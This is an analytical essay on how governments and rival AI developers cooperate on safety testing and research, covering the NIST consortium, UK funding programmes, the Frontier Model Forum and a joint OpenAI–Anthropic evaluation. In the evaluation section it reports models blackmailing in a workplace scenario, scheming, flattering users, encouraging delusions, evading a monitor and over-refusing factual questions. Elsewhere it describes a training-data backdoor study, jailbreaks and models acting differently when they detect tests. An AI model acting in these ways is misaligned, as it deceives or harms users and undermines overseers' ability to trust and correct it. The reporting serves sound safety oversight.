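The consortium's members first met in person in December 2024, ten months after its launch. By then it had more than 290 members, working on five subjects: AI-made content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), model safety and security, and managing the risks of generative AI.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* summarises the groups' presentations. One group had studied how organisations could use a common template to report how they manage AI risks. Another had looked at how to test whether a model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The second group divided the problem into measuring what the model can do, working out how someone might misuse it, and designing the test. Members also discussed how hard it is to prevent misuse of models that companies offer as online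 services.

This was useful groundwork, since companies can't compare results until they agree on what they are measuring. But the summary describes no experiment that rivals ran together and gives no findings about any particular model. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The December summary makes that criticism slightly too harsh, but outsiders still cannot tell what most members contributed.

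### A new name and a long pause

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the consortium's host, the AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A month later the administration's AI Action Plan called for the consortium to develop a science of measurement that would promote AI development. Little happened in public until 29 May 2026, when NIST (2026) announced a new name and a revised research programme for the consortium and reopened it to applicants.

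NIST put the membership at more than 280 organisations, but existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. It is unclear how many have. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, updated at the end of July, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that they had largely stopped. By October NIST had replaced "artificial intelligence" on the membership page with "super intelligence", the president's preferred term, but the consortium had kept its name.

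NIST divided the new programme among six groups. One writes early drafts of standards for testing AI systems, and another prepares templates for documenting data and models. A third looks for gaps in evaluation methods, while a fourth develops tools for NIST's own programme on the risks and effects of AI. The fifth works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on language model faults such as false information and leaks of sensitive data, so that intelligence analysts can rely on the models. The sixth resumes the work on chemical and biological security.

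Some of the consortium's work is closer to writing standards than to research. The chemical and biological group deals most directly with catastrophic misuse, but NIST describes the group's task only as sharing insights about how to measure and evaluate the danger.

NIST has also tightened its limits on what members may say. In 2024 it promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The amended agreement allows each member one scripted public statement about the consortium, and members must clear opinion articles with NIST before publishing them. Companies often need such rules to protect confidential data, but these rules also stop members from saying publicly that the consortium is achieving little.

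According to the scripted statement, NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium. So the consortium cannot measure how well rivals' products work, which PARTS does for automatic braking.

### Testing one company at a time

The government evaluates companies' models under separate agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, the consortium's first year, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of leading developers giving the government early access to their models to five. Meta, a founding member of the consortium, was not among them.

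By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not released. CAISI said that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what could happen if someone got past a model's refusals, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to do so. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

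The centre's agreements give the government far more information about models than the consortium does, but they are no more binding on a company that decides to withdraw.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a further arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of these abilities within 60 days. The head of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

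A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the "broader release" that Mondaq described, so the government could see a model well over 30 days before the public does.

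The order says that its section on testing does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by the August deadline. They had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass. But the government could publish the rules on access and confidentiality without revealing the questions.

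The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury. AI models can now find flaws in software very quickly, so several companies may find the same flaw or report more flaws than the software's maintainers can fix. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the searches, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which need fixing first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. This is the most collaborative part of the order, but it deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, and sharing those reveals much less about how a company's model works.

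| | NIST AI Consortium | Agreements with individual developers | Executive Order 14409 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 280 organisations and NIST | One developer and the government | One developer and the government, then trusted partners |
| Developer's contribution | Expertise, data, models or other help | Models before release, often with fewer safeguards | Covered models up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them |
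| Main subject | Methods of measurement | National security risks | Hacking abilities |
| Access to results | Members, and the public if NIST publishes | The government and the developer | The government, which may share them with developers and researchers |

### Why sensitive tests happen in private

The government probably never intended to run its most sensitive tests in the consortium, since the first two-party agreements date from the same year. An unreleased model shows what a company is about to sell, and its release date is competitively sensitive, so exchanging it with rivals could raise antitrust concerns. A version without safeguards could also be dangerous if misused. No developer would want to show either to more than 280 organisations, and many of their employees would also lack the clearance for classified work.

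Events in June gave developers another reason for caution. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic refused, arguing that the flaw was narrow, and the administration imposed export controls. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it shut off public access to both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

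Amazon may have been right to raise the alarm. But a developer that lets a rival examine its model now risks the rival reporting a weakness to officials and getting the model pulled from the market. A private test with the government carries some of the same risk, though a competitor doesn't choose what to report.

### What rivals lose

A company that sees only its own results can't tell whether a bad score reflects a problem with its model or with the test. Other laboratories might also find errors that the government's testers missed, much as a second pathologist's reading exposed disagreements in the kidney studies.

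Companies may also repeat each other's mistakes. If testers find a series of questions that gets past one developer's safeguards, the same questions might work on a competitor's model. The competitor may not learn of them until someone has used them to cause harm. The executive order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to officials.

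The government could reduce these losses without showing anyone a rival's results, much as MITRE does for carmakers. Suppose it ran the same attack on five companies' models, and the attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time on average. A company whose own figure was 20 per cent could work out the average for the other four:

(5 × 30 − 20) ÷ 4 = 32.5 per cent

It would know that its safeguards were better than average but could not identify any rival's figure. With only two companies, each could work out the other's figure by subtraction, so PARTS requires at least three. Five developers are enough for this simple comparison if they all take the same test. In its May announcement, CAISI said the agreements would support information-sharing, but it did not say whether companies would receive comparisons with one another.

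### Is a large consortium worth having?

A large membership makes a shared method more legitimate. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote a safety test by themselves, critics could reasonably suspect them of choosing one that their own models would pass. Universities and independent testers can object to a weak method, and banks and hospitals know how models fail in everyday use. In launch statements collected by NIST, METR's chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, welcomed the consortium as a way to advance the science of AI evaluation. Such statements are partly publicity, but METR does need other organisations to understand and accept its methods.

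Common measurement is also valuable. If one company counts an answer as dangerous only when it contains complete instructions, while another counts any useful hint, their scores are hard to compare. Companies can agree on a definition without sharing secrets, and the benefit grows as more organisations adopt it. A consortium of several hundred members is therefore a sensible choice for developing templates, definitions and general test methods.

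The consortium's size also slows the work and limits what members share. NIST must approve every organisation, and each agreement must name every employee who takes part, even informally, so a new colleague has to wait for a signed amendment. NIST selects qualified applicants first-come, first-served, which is fair but does little to bring in the people with the most relevant data. In a group this large, a careful company lawyer will probably approve only material the company would be willing to publish.

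The consortium has also depended heavily on whichever administration is in office, which can change its name and the subjects it works on. In October, the president gave a new body the job of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The body reports to him and his chief of staff. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reported that a new government task force, led by the director of national intelligence, set up committees and a study of risks at its first meeting. If the task force becomes the main place where companies and officials discuss safety, developers will have less reason to send their best people to NIST's working groups.

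Developers may already prefer to do difficult technical work in small groups rather than through the consortium. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The consortium was set up to solve this kind of measurement problem, and all three partners were founding members, but Anthropic described the project as work among the four companies.

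## The UK Alignment Project and AI Biosecurity Lab

NIST cannot fund its consortium's members, and it doesn't ask them for cash. The British government has set up two programmes that combine public money with contributions from rival AI developers. The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which ministers announced in October 2026, will use the companies' models to detect and counter biological threats. In AI, these programmes come closest to the joint funding that carmakers and EPA provide for HEI.

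### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, among the backers. Canada's AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders and several philanthropic and private funders also took part. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

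Rival companies are therefore contributing to the same programme, but most have not said how much. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was providing computing resources. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, described the grants that Canada funds.

| Backer | Announced contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) in grant money |
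| AWS | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Computing resources, no sum given |
| Microsoft | Funding, no sum given |
| Canadian funders | Grants to four researchers, including two of $165,000 each for the first year |
| Private investors | Venture capital for start-ups, in exchange for shares |

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million added in February. The announcements do not show how much came from taxpayers or how much of the total is computing credits, so outsiders cannot tell whether government and industry contribute similar amounts, as HEI's sponsors are meant to.

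### How AISI chose the projects

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Institute researchers, called research sponsors, read an initial short proposal for each project and shortlisted 101. They judged whether the idea was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could carry it out.

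A sponsor then spent about four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the finished applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. Sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might have favoured projects they had helped write.

Sixty projects in eight countries received funding, about one in 13 of the original applications but three in five of those shortlisted, so AISI's staff did most of the selection at the first stage. They also influenced what people applied to study. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, which introduced the research agenda, says it covered some topics in more detail because AISI's teams and their collaborators had worked on them. Researchers could propose other topics, but a newcomer would naturally have looked at the agenda first.

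### Whether the funders influence the choice

The rules allow companies to influence which projects get money. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms for the grants it pays for. A company could therefore favour research that suits its products, or just decline to fund a project it considers weak.

OpenAI denies any such influence, writing in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not affect the selection process and only increased the number of approved projects AISI could fund. The timing makes this plausible, since AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced the grant. But OpenAI was speaking only for itself, and Anthropic and AWS had been backers from the start.

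The project also has seven expert advisers, whose job is to guide its direction and research focus:

- Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal
- Shafi Goldwasser, University of California, Berkeley
- Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon University
- Sydney Levine, Google DeepMind
- Andrea Lincoln, Boston University
- Marcelo Mattar, New York University
- Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation

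Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, and Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. In AISI's description of the selection process, the advisers have no formal role in picking winners, and AISI promised to take conflicts of interest into account. Alignment is a small field, so a fund that excluded everyone connected to an adviser would lose some good applicants. Still, AISI could remove any doubt by publishing how it handled LawZero's application.

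### Who owns the results

The researchers own what they discover, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The project receives a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use their discoveries and can sublicense them to others. A useful method could therefore reach several developers, including any that had not paid for the research.

Publication is less certain, because AISI expected to decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder. A university with a government grant would normally publish. A start-up that had sold shares to investors might have commercial reasons to keep a result confidential, and AISI warned that such projects could face extra conditions. HEI has a much stronger rule, which requires every study to end in a public report.

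### What the researchers study

AISI recruited mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI with two main components, one that proposes explanations and another that checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from and how reliable each source is, which should help it distinguish facts from opinions.

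At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, but many combinations of numbers can do about equally well. Developers cannot easily predict which combination training will produce, and some may lead to safer behaviour than others. With Silverstein's method, the chance of reaching each combination follows a known mathematical distribution, so developers might be able to steer training towards the safer ones. The project will test whether this works at a meaningful scale. It builds partly on *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), which appeared in January, before AISI announced the grants, and credits other funders.

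A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave well during the test and differently afterwards, so a good score may mean little. This problem affects AISI's own evaluations, and all the developers have an interest in solving it. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a two-year grant for five full-time researchers in Germany to measure this ability and find ways to counteract it. They plan to release their tests and code for anyone to use.

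### An early result that could worry the backers

In September 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from the project, cast doubt on a method for making models safer. In this method, developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave before they teach it to answer users. They hope the model will then apply the same principles in situations that its later training doesn't cover.

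The researchers invented a shipping business in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading run. One version of the model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then trained both versions on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of ship, and tested them on cases where the two led to different choices.

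They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive:

| What the model had read about | Followed that motive after the original examples | Followed that motive after 2% of the examples changed |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

A few contrary examples thus outweighed 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about how to behave. The charter model still endorsed the charter when researchers asked about it, even after it had largely stopped following it, so an evaluation that relied on asking a model about its values would have missed the change.

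Reading about a rule also worked poorly when the later examples did not demonstrate it. In another experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a version that had never read the charter. That is a real improvement, but a developer could not rely on 53 per cent compliance for an important rule.

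The invented business is much simpler than the work people give to commercial models, and the researchers pieced together the training method from public information. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that the leading companies may use a different method, and ask them to be more open. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which is among the project's backers, had reported earlier in 2026 that some benefits of this kind of training survive later stages.

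The study is a good sign for the project's independence, because it questions a method that one of the funders has promoted. It also shows a limit of grants. The outside researchers had neither Anthropic's training data nor its exact method, so they could not check, as Anthropic could, whether the company's own training has this weakness.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government promised a second round of applications that summer. AISI later wrote on the Alignment Project website, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It reported that the first round had awarded the whole £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project, so a second round would have needed new money.

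AISI has also run smaller schemes. Its *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund offering £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and a programme on risks to wider society that supported 20 projects. These may keep some researchers in the field, but the Alignment Project recommends that its own projects last no more than two years. For a long time, by contrast, HEI could plan on five years of steady public funding, which makes it easier to hire people and start long studies.

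Even the full £27 million (about $36 million) is small by the industry's standards. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* put Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion. The fund has to last for the length of its projects, yet it equals only about 0.3 per cent of what Anthropic spent in that one year.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the government announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to spot emerging biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more in support. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the government's description of what each company will contribute:

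| Company | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Scientists for joint research, and possibly access to its Gemini and specialised science models |
| Basecamp Research | Its AI models for biology, and technical expertise |

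Google DeepMind's commitment is less definite, because it will only "look to provide" access to its models. But it does have experience in biosecurity. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reported that the company and its sister firm, Isomorphic Labs, had already started their own programme to help governments and scientists prevent and respond to outbreaks.

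The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government wants philanthropists to help fund it. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported at the launch that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge.

Only part of the lab's work would count as joint safety research. Its mission includes addressing risks such as AI models helping someone create a dangerous pathogen. But its first tasks, early detection and medical countermeasures, would be worth doing even if AI had created no new danger.

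The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) will work with the lab to prepare for health emergencies and to inform the rules for medicines designed with AI. The Alignment Project has no such link to a regulator. But the MHRA has no general power over how OpenAI or Anthropic trains and releases its models. It also has no announced role in choosing the lab's research or judging its methods, whereas the FDA decided which of the drug companies' kidney tests to accept.

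### What £200 million in credits is worth

A model credit is prepaid use of a developer's AI. The developer normally values the credit at the price a customer would pay, which can be very different from what it costs the developer to provide or what it saves the laboratory.

Suppose a company promises a laboratory £100 million in credits, and the laboratory uses £70 million of them before they expire. If the company spends 40 pence to provide each pound of credit used, the promise costs the company £28 million. If the laboratory would have spent only £40 million of £100 million in cash on AI models, and the rest on scientists and equipment, the credits save the laboratory £40 million.

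If a second company made the same promise on the same terms, the two together would spend £56 million. The government would then pay 64 per cent of the lab's real cost (100 ÷ 156), compared with a third in the headline figures. These numbers are invented, since neither company has published its costs or the terms of its credits. A company's cost could be lower if it has idle computers, or higher if it has to turn away paying customers.

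Another drawback of credits is that a lab can use them only with the company that issued them. If Anthropic releases a much better biology model than OpenAI's, the lab cannot spend its OpenAI credits on it. AWS's contribution to the Alignment Project is more flexible because researchers can use cloud computing to run and modify any model they can download, as well as for other calculations.

But part of what the companies are offering may be worth more than its price. Developers restrict what their public models will do in biology because the same abilities could help someone make a weapon, so even a laboratory with plenty of cash might be unable to buy the version it needs. Anthropic's technical support could also save the lab's scientists months of work. The government should therefore report credits, access and staff time separately from cash, as HEI does for its sources of income in its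 accounts.

### Relying on companies that the government tests

AISI does not need the companies' money for its own work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put AISI's government backing at £360 million in May, and the October package added £120 million for testing and research. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than a twentieth of the October increase and pays for outside researchers.

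AISI needs access to the companies' models, which more public money cannot guarantee. It was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. AISI released its findings six days after the company announced the model, and they were valuable to security experts worldwide. But a developer that disliked a report could give AISI less time with its next model, or none, and AISI's staff know this when they write their reports.

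The Biosecurity Lab could create a similar dependence elsewhere in government. If health officials came to rely on a warning system built around one company's model, ministers might hesitate to restrict that model even if AISI found it dangerous. The people involved also know each other well. Matt Clifford, quoted praising the lab on behalf of Anthropic in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* (Reid, 2026), leads the company's international affairs and was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

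The government's answer to such concerns is mainly the lab's structure. The lab will manage its own work independently and be separate from AISI, so the people who test OpenAI's models will not also be spending OpenAI's credits. It will have several suppliers, which should make it easier to replace one that withdraws. These protections are sensible, but ministers have not explained what would happen to the lab's work if a company ended its support after a dispute over testing or regulation.

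### Do the rivals research together?

Both programmes bring rivals and public money together, but neither yet has them doing research with one another.

| | Alignment Project | AI Biosecurity Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contribute | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contribute |
| Public money | Yes, but the share is unclear | £100 million |
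| Regulator | None among the backers | MHRA, which regulates medicines |
| Shared results | Expected in most cases, but not guaranteed | No rules announced |
| Who does the research | Universities, non-profits and start-ups | The lab's staff and partners |

OpenAI defends the Alignment Project's division of labour by arguing that companies are best placed to do research that requires their most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It says outsiders can explore theories and unusual ideas that no company would pursue. This is a good argument for funding outsiders, but under this division each company still studies its most advanced models alone, and those are the models for which a second company's scrutiny would be most useful.

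AISI has done joint research of this more sensitive kind, one company at a time. In October 2025, it published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden flaw in a model, which made it produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number needed stayed roughly the same for models of very different sizes, so an attacker would not need to control a large share of a big model's training data. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with AISI for joint research, including on how to monitor a model's reasoning.

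These partnerships come closer to joint research than the grants do, because company and government scientists work together. But each partnership involves only one frontier developer, so rivals may not learn of a weakness they share. The American government's private tests have the same limitation. Several companies could run the midtraining experiment on their own models and let AISI publish only the combined results. Each developer could then check whether a few contrary examples undo its safety training without showing its rivals how that training works.

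## The Frontier Model Forum and direct work between AI companies

AI developers have also cooperated on safety without public money. They exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry non-profit. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the two companies now plan to create a private body with Google to set safety standards.

### What Forum members may tell one another

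Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six are American. TechCentral reported in July 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the group. Because the companies run the Forum themselves, it lacks the separation between sponsors and decision-makers that HEI maintains for most of its research.

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

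| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in a model | Jailbreaks, or harmful material that someone has planted in the training data |
| Threats to a model | Groups trying to break into or manipulate it, and the methods they use |
| Dangerous abilities | Helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, acting without human control |

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary and covers only serious risks to national security and public safety. The agreement probably would not apply if a developer learned that its chatbot was harming vulnerable users. Initially, only Forum members could receive the information. This discourages free-riding, but a developer outside the Forum may not hear of an attack that would also work on its own model.

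According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

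The update gives no figures, and outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members sent, whether every member contributed, or whether anyone fixed a model as a result. ASIAS, the airlines' programme, also keeps its records confidential, but federal auditors have counted them and reported the gaps. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, notes that the full agreement is not public either, so it is unclear whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

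The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that he had joined because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information from the industry. So far, the Forum's most sensitive channel is between companies. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that information sharing and incident reporting serve different purposes and that combining them could make both work badly. The argument has some merit, since engineers need technical details quickly while an overseer needs a complete record. But the same distinction means that a government should not treat the members' private exchanges as a substitute for a duty to report accidents.

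### A common scale for jailbreaks

In the dispute over Fable 5, Amazon and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that less capable models from its rivals could do the same thing.

The Forum has since published a method for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains, an assessor scores each jailbreak in four categories and combines the scores:

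- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do
- capability scope, or how wide a range of abilities it unlocks
- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery

Anthropic's argument about Fable 5 would presumably affect the first score, because a jailbreak adds little if weaker models can already do the same work. A company could also use the ratings to decide which flaws to fix first.

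The framework may have grown out of work that Anthropic announced with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after the Fable 5 dispute. All four companies and OpenAI welcomed the framework's release, and the Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The pathologists' disagreements in the kidney studies suggest that assessors may differ. If one company's experts call a flaw severe and another's call it minor, a common scale will do little to help the companies agree on how serious it is.

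### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founding members also pay for outside research. In October 2023 they and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The UK Alignment Project awarded more than three times as much in a single round.

The fund has made two rounds of grants, the first of which began in April 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the second, which gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations in December 2025. The fund had asked for proposals about a year earlier and received over 100. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

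The Meridian Institute managed the fund from the beginning but announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over between the two rounds. The companies' own association now manages grants to people who study the companies' products. The researchers may still be free to publish unwelcome findings, but it was easier to trust that the companies would not favour convenient projects when an outside organisation managed the fund.

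The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. It does not state how much is left, but the second round alone used roughly half of the original sum. Unless donors add more, the fund will probably end after a few more grants.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models. They published the results on the same day in August. A researcher from Apollo Research helped arrange the exercise, and no government took part.

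Each company used the other's public API, the connection through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Both relaxed some of the safety filters outside their models, because those filters would have blocked many of the test questions. Anthropic tested four released OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested two released Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4). Both ran the same tests on their own models for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exercise now matters mainly as a trial of how rivals can work together.

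Anthropic used an AI agent to play the user in long, invented conversations. For the main tests of harmful behaviour, it ran about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns with each model. A second AI system scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user), and several eventually encouraged users who appeared delusional.

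OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided false statements and scheming. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reported that the scheming tests used 13 scenarios from Apollo Research.

| Test | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 did this in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
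| Blackmail in an invented workplace | Anthropic | o3 did this in 9% of trials, o4-mini in 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Answering difficult factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but gave more false answers |
| Scheming | OpenAI | Average rates were below 25% for all the models; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

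The figures do not support a ranking of the two companies. Anthropic had to change the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so it could not compare their rates directly with those of other models. It also tested OpenAI's models through software it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations, which Bowman and colleagues attributed to their own software. A similar problem affected a test of whether models could carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded more often, but most of the gap reflected how well each model worked with Anthropic's software.

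OpenAI tested each model on 60 forbidden questions, with about 20 variations of each question, and an automated grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader had often marked polite refusals that offered harmless advice as failures, and it made this mistake more often with Claude's style of answer.

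Anthropic reported that a competitor's model often matched or outperformed its own, and OpenAI offered reasons to discount much of an advantage that its own test had given it. These admissions are the best evidence that the exercise was honest. The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to avoid misunderstandings. Each company chose which tests to run, and nobody independent checked how they made these choices.

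OpenAI said that Anthropic's results supported its existing research priorities, such as reducing sycophancy and misuse, and that the unusual scenarios had tested its models in areas it normally examined less. It thought common testing software would make future exchanges easier, and suggested that the American and British government institutes could help with this. Anthropic said it had gained new evidence about its models' weaknesses and improved its tools.

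But Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety work, because they took a lot of organising and its staff were less skilled at running another company's models. It argued that publishing the tests would help more developers for less effort. This is convincing for released models, because anyone who can pay for access can run a published test. Publishing doesn't help when a test requires an unreleased model or relaxed filters, which only the developer can provide.

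### A second exchange that stalled

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* summarised a September report by The Information, a technology news site. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep data from the tests. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, added that the talks took place earlier in the year with lawyers present, and that the agreement would have excluded unreleased models.

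The companies do not seem to have completed the deal. Mint described the negotiations as continuing, but the headline of The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests that they had already come close and stopped. An investment column, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), relayed an account that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

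Ehsan suggests two obstacles that could have mattered. One is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, using the stronger model's answers. A tester collects many answers, so the promise not to keep data may have been meant to prevent distillation. The other is liability. Musk, who had suggested a similar idea, said a company that released a model after a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability.

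Neither obstacle stopped the 2025 exercise, which also covered only released models. The risk of liability may have grown since then, as models have become more capable of causing harm. That risk also helps make the tests useful to the public, because a company that might have to explain itself in court is less likely to ignore a warning. Ehsan argues that a rule requiring every developer to take part would remove the disadvantage of going first.

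### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

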